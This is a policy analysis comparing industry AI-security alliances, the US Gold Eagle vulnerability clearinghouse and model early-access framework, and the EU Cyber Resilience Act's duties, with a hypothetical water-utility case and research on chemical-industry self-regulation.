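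The group's small size helps keep information secret. A method for defeating one model's safeguards often works on others, so competitors have good reason to warn each other and to tell nobody else until they have a defence. Circulating such a method through an ISAC with hundreds of members would be risky.

But the agreement leaves out the organisations that a misused model might attack. If a developer finds an account planning an attack on water companies, a warning to rival developers may stop the attacker from switching models. The water companies also need a warning, which the developer would have to give them directly or through the government or an ISAC.

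According to CNA, OpenAI and other AI firms often disclosed break-ins by their agents weeks or months after they happened, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. The developers may have warned one another sooner through the Forum, but victims such as Hugging Face were not party to the agreement.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft belong to both the Forum and the ACI, so they could share some lessons between the two, as far as their confidentiality commitments allow. Anthropic and OpenAI were not among the technology companies that the ACI named in September.

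## The US government's coordination group for AI and cybersecurity

On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a group for AI developers, operators of essential services and federal agencies to find and fix vulnerabilities together. Membership is voluntary for companies, so the group is the US government's nearest equivalent to the industry alliances. Ten days later, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

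### The executive order

The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the full text. Trump gave the agencies short deadlines for a long list of tasks, of which these matter most to defenders outside government:

| Who | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury, consulting the National Security Agency (NSA), the cyber defence agency CISA and the national cyber director | Form a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for vulnerabilities, checks them and helps distribute patches | 30 days |
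| CISA | Issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies, and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools | 30 days |
| Office of Management and Budget | Find out whether existing grant programmes have money for developers of AI that detects vulnerabilities | 30 days |
| Treasury, NSA and CISA | Design a test of models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for early government access | 60 days |

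The order provides no new money, so everything in it depends on funds Congress has already approved. Its only line about grants covers detection, although the shortage is in repair.

Trump had planned to sign the order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of the text. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, reports that he changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and technology executives. According to a Politico report cited by SiliconANGLE (2026), an early draft asked developers to give the government access to models up to 90 days before release. The signed order asks for up to 30 days. But Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, notes that the signed text is nearly identical to a draft that leaked on 22 May. Either the access period was the main change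 after the calls, or the drafters had already shortened it.

### Who belongs to Gold Eagle

The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, on 14 July, twelve days after the deadline. The Treasury runs it with CISA and the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense.

The White House credited "open-source software partners" and infrastructure companies with helping to build Gold Eagle but named none of them. Anthropic has said it would take part, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, also included developers of open-source AI models, again without naming them. Other coverage mentions only providers of open-source software, so it is uncertain whether companies such as Nvidia or Meta belong. Outsiders know less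 about who belongs to this public body than about who belongs to QuiltWorks.

The Treasury is an unusual place for this work, though the choice may be explained by large banks being among the first users of Mythos. Katie Moussouris, who runs the consultancy Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards on disclosing and handling vulnerabilities, argues that coordination depends on trust and that the Treasury has no history with the people who find and fix flaws. CISA and the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a team at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated disclosures since 1988, have worked with those people for decades.

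### What happens to a reported flaw

Gold Eagle adds software that sorts vulnerability reports before they reach an older platform, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), where finders, software makers and coordinators discuss flaws privately. CERT/CC has run VINCE since 2020. *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), an analysis by the law firm K&L Gates, explains that the sorting software is the new part, although some reports of the launch described VINCE as new. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* dates the software to August, a month after the White House said that Gold Eagle had begun taking in vulnerabilities.

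A report now passes through four steps:

1. Someone submits a flaw that they found with AI. People who found a flaw in the traditional way still go straight to VINCE.
2. Gold Eagle's software checks whether the flaw is real and removes duplicates.
3. If the report meets CISA's requirements for coordinated disclosure, it becomes a case in VINCE.
4. CERT/CC and CISA work with the software's maker on a patch or a temporary protection, allow users time to apply it, and then publish a CVE entry and an advisory.

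CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* sets out the rules for the last step. CISA has no fixed embargo. If a maker does not respond, or will not agree to a reasonable timetable, CISA may publish the flaw 45 days after first trying to make contact, whether or not a patch exists. This is shorter than the 90 days Anthropic now allows, but longer than the 30 days it will allow for serious flaws from January.

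CISA also promises that the government will not keep secret the flaws people report to it. Reports made through its disclosure programme are exempt from the Vulnerability Equities Process, in which US agencies decide whether to disclose a flaw they know about or save it for spying. This matters for Gold Eagle because the Treasury had to consult the NSA, which breaks into foreign networks, in forming it. The exemption may not cover flaws the government finds itself, because CISA's page predates Gold Eagle and addresses only reported flaws. The order also tells the clearinghouse to discover flaws, and a senior official told reporters that it would use closed models such as Mythos to do so.

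The legal position of those who find flaws is also unclear. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reports a lawyer's warning that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by submitting flaws. The Treasury's involvement will not reassure banks, since one of its bureaus supervises them. The 2015 information-sharing law offers protection until 11 December, but K&L Gates doubts that companies can assume it covers a report sent through a university's platform. A White House official told The Record that without the law the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" (*Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*). Independent researchers rely on a weaker protection, a Justice Department policy against prosecuting good-faith security research. Any administration can change that policy, and it does not stop a company from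 suing.

### What the clearinghouse can add

Gold Eagle was meant to keep people from duplicating work on the same software, but it can do this only for participants. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, Moussouris points out that researchers around the world will keep scanning whatever they like and reporting directly to maintainers. She expects a smaller gain, with government agencies and a few companies avoiding repeating one another's searches.

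Its second task, checking that findings are real, may be less necessary than it was in the spring. Dan Lorenc, head of the software security firm Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive (*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, 2026) that organisations had become much better at telling real flaws from false ones. The curl project's experience with Anthropic's reports suggests otherwise, at least for small teams. A government analyst with only slight knowledge of hundreds of projects would probably also forward bugs that put no users at risk.

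The best argument for Gold Eagle is that it could help organizations after a patch exists. The government knows which industries foreign spies and criminal gangs are trying to hack, and could use this to tell a water company which of a thousand patches to install first. If the company cannot install a patch, CISA could suggest another protection. Gold Eagle could also circulate patches that users write for old versions of software. A public list of patches like those OVHcloud made for PHP might have helped small hosting companies without engineers.

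A central body can only partly determine which updates an organisation should install first. CISA's directive on how federal agencies should rank updates has four criteria, and by Moussouris's count two or three of them depend on the organisation. A hospital and a bank with the same flaw may therefore be right to fix it at different times.

Industry has also built much of this already. Besides Akrites and Lightwell, there is Athena, a coordination system for open-source software that Chainguard started with Cisco, Cloudflare, JPMorganChase and others. Alex Stamos, now at the security firm Corridor, told Cybersecurity Dive that "the private sector is doing a great job here" and that the government did not need to step in. Stamos and Lorenc both work for companies that sell in this market, and Moussouris advises organisations on disclosure. But their views differ too much for commercial interest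 to explain all of them. Lorenc, whose company runs the most direct competitor to Gold Eagle, hopes to cooperate with it.

A store of unpatched flaws would be very valuable to a thief. Moussouris asks why anyone would hack a thousand organisations when they could hit "one bug jackpot". She also recalls that keys to CISA's Amazon cloud accounts sat in a public code repository for six months. Arghire (2026) reported in *US Treasury's FinCEN Disconnects Systems Following Cyber Incident* that FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, took some of its systems offline in November after a cyber incident. The incident has no known connection with Gold Eagle, but CISA and the Treasury, which run the clearinghouse, have both had trouble protecting their own systems.

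In July, officials said they were still building a way to share information about flaws without leaks. The government does not appear to have published any results by early December, such as the number of reports received or flaws fixed. Moussouris had urged it at the start to record how long repairs had been taking, because otherwise "nobody will know if it helped".

### Early access to new models

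Trump's order also deals with models that nobody outside the developer has used yet. The director of the NSA decides, using a classified test, whether a model's cyber abilities are strong enough to make it a "covered frontier model". Under the voluntary framework, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model still in development would qualify;
- give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners;
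- choose those partners together with the government.

The 30-day period comes before the release to trusted partners, not the public release. If Anthropic had used the framework for Mythos Preview, officials could have tested the model before Project Glasswing began and helped decide who joined, which Anthropic otherwise decided alone. They would also have had a month to warn hospitals or patch federal systems.

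The order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for new models, and a developer that ignores the framework breaks no rule in it. But agencies can apply pressure in other ways, and they used one before the framework was due.

### The order that took two models offline

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models. Export controls restrict which goods and technology may go to foreign countries and foreign people. The administration cited security worries, according to The Record. The administration first let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations, and both models returned on 1 July.

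An alliance has no comparable power. CrowdStrike can drop a partner from QuiltWorks, and the Linux Foundation can refuse an applicant, but the excluded company can keep selling its products. The Commerce Department, without Anthropic's consent, stopped the company from serving its own customers, whether or not they belonged to any programme. Only a government could force a developer to withdraw a model that was helping criminals shut down hospitals.

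The same government decision also hurt defenders by interrupting access to the newest version of the model just ten days after Glasswing expanded. Officials could act so quickly because Anthropic runs its models on servers it controls and has to obey American law. The order could not have worked on an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

The main legal objection is that the government has in effect created a licensing system, which its own order disclaims. Lawfare, a national security law publication, made this argument in October in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. The article also cites OpenAI's decision to limit the release of GPT-5.6 at first because the government asked. A company that has just seen a competitor lose two products will find such a request hard to refuse, so the framework is voluntary mostly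 in name.

The government can fairly reply that the disclaimer covers only the section of the order that creates the framework, that the Commerce Department's power over exports comes from other laws, and that the order gives companies no rights they could enforce in court. It is harder to say whether the power over exports applies here. Someone abroad who uses Mythos receives text while the model stays on the developer's servers, so it is debatable whether the developer has exported the model at all. And a rule about foreigners does not obviously justify deciding which American organisations may use an American product.

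The other objection concerns secrecy. The test for covered models is classified, and The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November. Keeping the test secret makes sense, because publishing it would show developers how to stay just below the threshold. That reason does not apply to the rules on who decides, how long a decision may take and how a company can appeal. Unless those rules are public, outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat competing developers alike. Applicants can learn considerably more from Anthropic's published conditions for Specialized Access, which it also runs jointly with the government.

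### The Five Eyes warning

On 22 June, while both models were offline, the heads of the cyber agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) published a joint warning. The agencies expected frontier AI to change attack and defence "fundamentally" within months, and told business leaders that assumptions about cyber risk could now go out of date in months instead of years.

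As Muncaster reports, they asked organisations to take five steps:

- limit unnecessary access and connections, and isolate systems that do not need to be connected;
- install patches faster;
- deal with old systems, especially those that no longer receive support;
- restrict who can reach sensitive systems, and check permissions regularly;
- rehearse for incidents on the assumption that some attacks will succeed.

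The last of these is the most realistic. If AI finds flaws faster than anyone can fix them, some attackers will get in, and an organisation that can contain a break-in and restore its systems will suffer less damage. The third is the most expensive, because replacing the computer that controls a pumping station can take years, and the agencies offered no money for it.

They also encouraged organisations to use AI to find vulnerabilities earlier and respond to incidents faster. The advice came at an awkward time for American defenders because their government had just taken two of the strongest models for that work off the market.

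### Whether CISA can do the work

CISA has a role in nearly every part of the June order. It must direct the civilian agencies, help small hospitals and banks, advise on frontier models and help run Gold Eagle, but it can compel only the civilian agencies. After the order, it told those agencies to fix flaws according to how much risk they pose and whether attackers can exploit them. The law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) notes that such directives generally do not apply to private companies.

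CISA took on these jobs in a weakened state. Stamos told Cybersecurity Dive that the Trump administration had hollowed it out, ended an important arrangement for working with industry and frozen many partnerships with infrastructure operators. He wants the government to rehire staff and rebuild those relationships instead of creating a new body. Michael Daniel has observed that CISA now sends fewer alerts, which fits that account. In August the agency still had an acting director, Nick Andersen. He sees Gold Eagle as a way to handle reports "at scale" that older platforms could not manage, and he told a security conference that month that defenders needed "ruthless prioritization".

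Automation will help with sorting, but people have to do much of the rest. Even Anthropic, with its own models and paid outside firms, could not check its findings as fast as they arrived. CERT/CC would face the same problem with less money. Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC does not have enough analysts for a programme of this size, and the publication reported that submissions could wait weeks or months for review. Sending a flaw straight to its maintainer may be better, since the maintainer might fix it in that time.

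Security practitioners complained in Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* that the engineers who install patches work for the operators, not for Gold Eagle. Moussouris wants the government to pay open-source maintainers, require companies that profit from open-source code to contribute to its upkeep, and consider making commercial vendors legally liable for flaws in their software. Paying maintainers requires money from Congress, and the other two proposals probably require new laws. An executive order cannot provide either.

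## The EU Cyber Resilience Act, a binding rule

The European Union has already done part of what Moussouris wants the United States to do. Its Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in October 2024, makes companies responsible for the security of the digital products they sell in the EU. National regulators can fine companies that break the rules and take their products off the market. The Act predates Mythos, but its duties apply whether a person or an AI model finds a flaw.

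Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are using. The other main duties start on 11 December 2027.

### Who has to comply

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers hardware and software that a company supplies commercially in the EU and that can connect to a device or network, such as routers, operating systems, phone apps and baby monitors. Medical devices, cars and aircraft fall under other laws. Small and foreign companies must also comply, as Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements* explains. The Act doesn't cover software that people use only through a browser, but it does cover a remote service that a product needs to work, such as the cloud system that lets a phone open a smart lock.

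The security vendors that lead the alliances therefore have to comply too. Firewalls, which Palo Alto Networks uses to deliver its virtual patches, are in the stricter of two classes of "important" products, and an outside body will have to assess them before sale. CrowdStrike's Falcon probably belongs in the less strict class, with antivirus software.

The Act does not cover open-source software that nobody makes money from, but a company that charges for open-source software becomes a manufacturer with the full set of duties. The Act also creates a category of "stewards", organisations that give lasting support to open-source projects used in commercial products. The PHP Foundation would probably qualify. From December 2027, stewards must have a written security policy and cooperate with regulators. They must also report exploited flaws in software they help develop, but regulators cannot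 fine them.

The Act puts most of the responsibility for open-source code on the companies that use it. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component will have to tell the maintainer, fix the flaw in its own product and share any fix it has written. This addresses the shortage of repair work more directly than most of the alliances do, because companies that profit from free code must contribute work to it. The companies do not have to pay the maintainer, who still has to check that the fix works for everyone else.

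### What manufacturers must build in, and for how long

From December 2027, a manufacturer must assess the security risks of a product and design it accordingly. Unless the assessment justifies an exception, the product must:

- go on sale without known vulnerabilities that attackers could use in practice;
- have secure settings by default;
- install security updates automatically where that is suitable, and let users switch this off;
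- keep out unauthorised users and protect stored data;
- expose as few points of attack as possible.

The manufacturer must also keep a machine-readable list of the product's main software components, so it can quickly tell whether a newly found flaw in one of them affects the product.

Manufacturers must fix vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected lifetime if that is shorter, and for longer if people can reasonably expect to use the product longer. Security updates must normally be free and must remain available for at least ten years. Before they pay, buyers must be able to see the month and year in which support ends.

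The rules leave two large gaps. Products that went on sale before 11 December 2027 must meet the design and repair requirements only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them afterwards, so millions of older routers will never have to meet them. The Act also does not require anyone to install updates, so longer support helps only the operators who do. Most PHP installations were running outdated versions when the October attacks began. A separate EU directive, NIS 2, sets security duties for operators of essential services.

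### The duty to report

A vulnerability counts as actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. Manufacturers must also report severe incidents that affect a product's security, such as an attacker taking over the channel used to send out its updates.

| Report | Actively exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
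|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days after a fix or other protection is available | Within a month after the fuller notification |

Manufacturers file reports through a single website run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Each report goes to ENISA and to a national incident response team, usually in the country where the company makes its decisions about product security. That team passes the report on to its counterparts wherever the product is on sale. The manufacturer must also warn affected users and tell them how to protect themselves. If the manufacturer does not do so in time, the national team can warn them instead.

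A European collection of unpatched flaws would tempt thieves as much as Gold Eagle's would in the United States. The Act reduces the danger by asking only for general information about how an exploit works. A national team may also delay sharing a report when doing so would create a security risk, for example while a flaw is under embargo. In the most sensitive cases, ENISA at first receives only an outline. The European Commission set detailed conditions for such delays in December 2025, according to its *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting.

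Under the Act, reporting does not by itself increase a company's legal liability. The Open Secure AI Alliance's SAFE proposal has no such protection.

A manufacturer that breaks the Act's main duties can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Small firms are exempt from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline. The article on fines applies from December 2027 with most of the Act, and only the article on reporting and the chapter on the bodies that assess products apply earlier. A manufacturer that reports late today therefore seems unlikely to face a fine under the Act, though national law might provide one. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* reports that national market surveillance authorities, the regulators that check products on sale, will enforce the reporting duty.

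### The first months

The reporting duty took effect on 11 September as enacted, and ENISA's website opened the same day. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a first version available only in English, where companies type each report into a web form because they cannot yet connect their own systems to the site. A company that sends its report to the wrong country's team may have to file again. The Act also lets anyone report flaws voluntarily, including unexploited ones. The site will not accept these reports until a later phase, so it cannot yet take in the many flaws that AI models find before attackers do.

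The Act requires little early evidence of its results. ENISA's first report on trends and the Commission's assessment of how well the platform works are both due by September 2028. Without earlier figures, outsiders cannot tell how many manufacturers are reporting or whether the warnings have stopped any attacks.

Later legislation does not appear to have changed the duty, but it may change where companies file. A company may have to report the same break-in under several EU laws, including those on data protection, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed a single EU entry point for these reports. In October 2026 the Council, which represents the member states, called for an entry point in each country instead, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler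 compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that negotiations will begin only after the European Parliament has agreed on its position.

### Two hundred reports, two exploited flaws

Suppose a company starts selling a new router in 2028, when all the Act's duties apply. Someone scans its software with an AI model and reports 200 flaws to the company. A customer then shows that attackers have used two of them to break into the customer's network.

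| Duty | The two exploited flaws | The other 198 |
|---|---|---|
| Report to the authorities | Required for each flaw, with the deadlines above | Not required |
| Tell users | Promptly, with steps they can take | When a fix is available |
| Repair | "Without delay" | "Without delay", in relation to the risk |

The 24 hours start when an initial check makes the company reasonably certain that attackers have exploited the flaw. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* explains that the company must make this check as soon as possible. The Commission's guidance sets no time limit for it, which matters if the customer's message is in the same queue as 200 AI reports. A company that sorts reports only by severity score could miss the two that started the 24 hours.

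The other 198 reports do not trigger the reporting duty, however serious the flaws are. Mondaq's *Preparing For The EU Cyber Resilience Act* confirms that a flaw found through good-faith research does not have to be reported unless there is evidence of exploitation. If attackers later exploit one of these flaws, perhaps after studying the patch, the company must report it within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation.

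The company still has to deal with the 198, but the Act requires it to do so "without delay" rather than within a set number of days. The company can therefore fix a flaw on the login page before one that an attacker can barely reach, but it is unclear whether three months is too long for a medium-severity flaw. Anthropic's 30-day deadline for serious flaws is more precise, so a company might move faster to avoid publication than to satisfy the regulator.

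The Act's restriction on sales gives the company a stronger incentive. The company may not release another router that it knows has a vulnerability attackers could use in practice. A bug in code that nobody can reach would not block the launch. Stenberg had to make the same distinction when he reviewed Anthropic's reports on curl.

If 60 of the flaws are in an open-source component, the company must report them to the component's maintainer. Twenty other router makers may use the same component and have the same duty, and the Act does not require them to combine their reports. Their separate reports could easily add to the load on maintainers already strained by AI reports. A shared process such as Akrites could collect the reports and fixes, but manufacturers would have to choose to use it.

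If the router had gone on sale in 2026 and the company had not substantially modified it, only the reporting duty would apply. The company would have to report the two exploited flaws and warn users, but the Act would not require it to fix any of the 200.

### Who writes the technical rules

The Act requires "protection from unauthorised access" but does not specify how a password manager or a router should provide it. Those details are left to harmonised standards, technical documents that the Commission requests from Europe's official standards organisations. A standard might, for example, require a different password for every router. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a product that follows the standard meets the requirements it covers. Manufacturers may use another method, but must then prove that it works. For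 some important products, this means paying an outside body to assess them.

ETSI is one of the standards organisations. Its members include manufacturers and telecoms companies, whose employees sit on the committees that draft the standards. Lupa.cz's Czech article *CRA se blíží. Připraveni na něj nejsme* reports that ETSI finished 17 final drafts in August, on products including password managers, antivirus software, network equipment and connected toys. The drafts then went to national standards bodies for consultation, in some cases until mid-November. ETSI still has to deal with the comments and approve the standards before the Commission can publish the references.

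The government depends on vendors here much as CoSAI does. Companies that make password managers know a great deal about how attackers break into them, and few officials could write a workable standard without that knowledge. They also have a reason to prefer requirements that their products already meet. Small manufacturers and volunteer maintainers have less time to attend the meetings where vendors could push for such requirements.

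Unlike CoSAI's sponsors, the vendors do not have the final say over the standards. The standards must meet the Act's requirements, and the national bodies can object to a draft. If the standards organisations refuse the Commission's request, miss the deadline or deliver unsuitable standards, the Commission can write the technical specifications itself, provided no suitable standard is expected.

### Objections and replies

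Manufacturers complain that the deadline is fixed while the standards they need are not ready. The Czech article notes that standards on important and critical products were due by 30 October 2026, but the drafts were still in consultation in November. It suggests that the Act may need a postponement like the one the EU granted in the summer of 2026 for parts of its AI Act, where standards were also late. The article appeared among the site's promotional pieces and advertises a conference with two talks on the Act, so there is a commercial interest in raising alarm, but its point about the dates is sound. A company that waits for the final standards could have only about a year to redesign a product.

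The Commission has kept the date of 11 December 2027. It replied in July with non-binding guidance containing 67 practical examples, which the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* presents as help for smaller companies in particular. The guidance clarifies much of what the law means, but it cannot replace the missing standards. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), manufacturers need not redesign older products under the guidance if their risk assessment shows that the existing protections are good enough. Makers of complex systems that are hard to change may use other safeguards, but they must document the reasons.

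Open-source maintainers worried instead that accepting money might make them manufacturers under the Act. Its preamble lists donations that exceed a product's costs as a possible sign of commercial activity, although it exempts donations accepted without the intention of making a profit. The Commission's more lenient guidance lets maintainers put a donation link on their website, even if the gifts exceed their costs, as long as the donation is not in effect a price for the software. They can also offer paid support separately. People who only contribute code to someone else's project have no duties under the Act. This should reassure most volunteers, though a court could still read the law differently.

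### ENISA's request for Anthropic's models

ENISA also wanted to find out what frontier models could do, but it had no legal power it could use for this. When Anthropic launched Mythos Preview, no EU body was among its partners. After several weeks of talks with the Commission, Anthropic offered ENISA access in late May. Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos*, a Slovak report, notes that the two sides still had to settle the terms, including what access Anthropic would receive to EU systems in return. Press reports in June that ENISA already had the model were therefore premature.

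The US export order that month restricted foreign access to Mythos, which made the talks harder. On 10 September, the Commission confirmed that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that the agreement did not include the newer Mythos 5.1. Britain's AI Security Institute, which had tested the first Mythos early on, did not get the newer version either, according to a person familiar with the matter, so Anthropic was not singling out the EU.

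The day after the Commission confirmed access to Mythos 5, every company selling digital products in the EU had to start reporting exploited flaws to ENISA within 24 hours. ENISA got access to the model, which could help it find such flaws, after five months of negotiation. By then it was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

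## What alliances can and cannot do compared with governments

Alliances generally have better tools than governments. CrowdStrike, for example, had Mythos months before ENISA did. But CrowdStrike cannot make another company fix its software, which European regulators will be able to do from December 2027. Governments can also reach organisations that no alliance covers.

The table groups the cases by who runs them. The Frontier AI Alliance, QuiltWorks, Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak are programmes run by vendors and developers. CoSAI, the Open Secure AI Alliance, the ISACs and the ACI are alliances run by their members. The table omits the August open letter because its signatories accepted no duties.

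| | Vendors' and developers' programmes | Members' alliances | US government | EU Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Palo Alto's began ten days after the Mythos announcement | CoSAI can approve a paper within weeks | Announced Gold Eagle six weeks after the order | Adopted in 2024, main duties from December 2027 |
| Models and data | Frontier models, clients' systems | Members' reports, open-weight models | Secret intelligence, and new models if developers agree | Compulsory reports of exploited flaws |
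| Non-members | Gain from patches to shared software | Can read published guidance | Can read public advisories | Gain from duties on every manufacturer that sells in the EU |
| Power to compel | Loss of access or partnership | Expulsion | Orders to civilian federal agencies, export controls on developers | Fines and sales bans |
| Independent checking | Outside firms check some of Anthropic's findings | None of members' own security | No published results from Gold Eagle | Regulators, plus outside assessors for some products |
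| Liability | Depends on the contract | The 2015 Act protects those who share threat information | The 2015 Act may not cover reports to Gold Eagle | Reporting a flaw does not by itself add liability |
| Permanence | Until the sponsor loses interest | While members keep paying | A president can revoke the order | Until the EU changes the law |

The US government has stopped things much faster than it has built them. It made Anthropic withdraw two models within days of the June order, but its AI-ISAC has still not opened. The permanence of laws also makes them harder to change. Anthropic can change its disclosure deadlines with a few weeks' notice, but the EU would need new legislation to move the Act's 2027 date.

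### One flaw in a small water utility

Suppose a town of 2,500 people runs its water plant through a control panel that staff can reach over the internet. The panel's software includes a small open-source library maintained by two volunteers, and a flaw in the library lets a stranger send commands to the pumps. The utility has one technician. Small American utilities typically have one to three technical employees who cover several roles, according to MeriTalk's *Compute Demand Raises Stakes for Water Utility Cybersecurity* (2026).

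Several organizations could find the flaw. Anthropic and Palo Alto Networks both scan thousands of open-source projects, and Gold Eagle's officials can search with closed models. Anyone else could look for it with an open-weight model of the kind the Open Secure AI Alliance promotes. The consultants in QuiltWorks or the Frontier AI Alliance would examine the plant only if the town hired them. CoSAI, the ISACs and the ACI do not normally search software for flaws.

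Warning the town is harder, because the finder tells the two volunteers, who have no idea that a control panel in a water plant contains their code. Only the panel's maker can make the connection, and a maker that sells only in the United States does not have to keep the component list that the Cyber Resilience Act requires. CISA could publish an advisory, and the water sector's ISAC could alert its members. The ISAC and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also publish a bulletin that anyone may read, WaterISAC's *National Security Information Sharing Bulletin* (2026), but only once a quarter. John Watters, who runs the security firm iCounter, complained in SC Media's *Unspecified actors making AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure* that advisories give good advice, but to utilities where one person looks after everything from email to the machines that run the plant.

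Akrites could help the volunteers write the patch, but the panel's maker then has to put it into an update, and the technician has to install it without interrupting the water supply. OpenAI's credits would not pay for the technician's time. In Texas, the utility could get free help with repairs from Project Watershed 250, a pilot that the state and the White House launched with private companies in August. Elsewhere, it might turn to the Water Watch Center, which the National Rural Water Association runs with the hacker collective DEF CON Franklin. *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help* (Geller, 2026) reports that the center pays security firms to monitor rural utilities for intruders and advise them. This arrangement reaches small operators better than most of the alliances do, because a body that answers to the utilities chooses and pays the vendors.

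No American body could routinely order the town to install the patch. CISA's binding directives cover only federal agencies. According to Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky's *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026), the EPA can require water systems to assess their risks and can act in an emergency, but it lacks clear authority to set general cybersecurity rules. In 2023 it tried to set such rules by reinterpreting existing regulations, then withdrew them after legal challenges. Some 45,000 American water systems serve 3,300 people or fewer, and many of these are too small for the EPA's rules to cover.

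In Europe, the Cyber Resilience Act would require the maker to fix any panel that went on sale after the Act's main duties start. It would not require the town to install the update, and a maker could reasonably decide against automatic updates for a water plant. The NIS 2 directive might require the utility to act, if the utility is large enough to be covered.

Nobody in either place would necessarily check that the technician had finished the job. The EPA comes closest to doing so. By its own count, reported in WaterWorld's *EPA addresses hundreds of cybersecurity vulnerabilities at U.S. water systems in 2025*, it found weaknesses at 277 American systems that year and worked with the utilities to remove 350 vulnerabilities. The country has about 150,000 drinking water and wastewater providers, so the EPA reached fewer than one in 500.

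The invented flaw might not be the town's most urgent problem. Starting in late July 2026, hackers attacked at least 30 water systems in 12 states, according to Willson (2026), *‘Frightening’ cyberattacks on water utilities renew calls for regulations*. In Braham, Minnesota, which has fewer than 2,000 residents, they shut down the controls of the treatment plant and well for several hours, and officials asked people to save water. Michael Garcia, a former CISA official who now works for a lobbying firm, told Willson that the attackers had exploited gaps in basic protections that the industry had known about for decades. Finding those gaps did not require a frontier model, and a longer list of flaws would not have helped Braham.

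### Chemicals: a code without penalties

Of other industries' attempts to regulate themselves, researchers have studied the American chemical industry's most closely. The industry adopted a program called Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The Chemical Manufacturers Association required every member to adopt the program's codes, which contained more than 100 practices for preventing pollution, running plants safely and dealing with neighbours. Members assessed their own progress each year. The association did not require outside checks, and by the time of the first large study it had not expelled a member for falling short.

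That study, King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), used the emissions that factories had to report to the EPA from 1987 to 1996. The data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms, of which between 130 and 160 were members. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and line of business. They then tested whether members improved faster than other firms.

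King and Lenox found no evidence that Responsible Care members reduced pollution faster than other firms. Firms that joined were dirtier than others in their line of business, and in the simpler analysis they improved more slowly after joining. When King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but few firms joined or left during the period, so this analysis had few membership changes to compare. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that Responsible Care reduced pollution, but weaker reason to believe it increased pollution. Members may also have looked dirtier at first because they reported their emissions more carefully.

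Later research found mixed effects. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied 3,278 plants and estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Their companion study, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), found that members had fewer accidents. The estimated reduction was 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year (69%) using one method but only 0.66 using another.

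Both results could be right, because an accident damages the company's own plant and workers, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. If security alliances work the same way, members will protect themselves better but do little for those who depend on their software. Mosk found that large firms fix their own code quickly while reports to outside maintainers pile up, which fits this explanation.

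Responsible Care did help the chemical industry's reputation. A disaster at one company also hurt others, but Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that this harm fell once the programme existed. Members can therefore benefit from a programme even if their conduct stays the same, which is why King and Lenox worried that dirty firms would use it as a "smoke screen".

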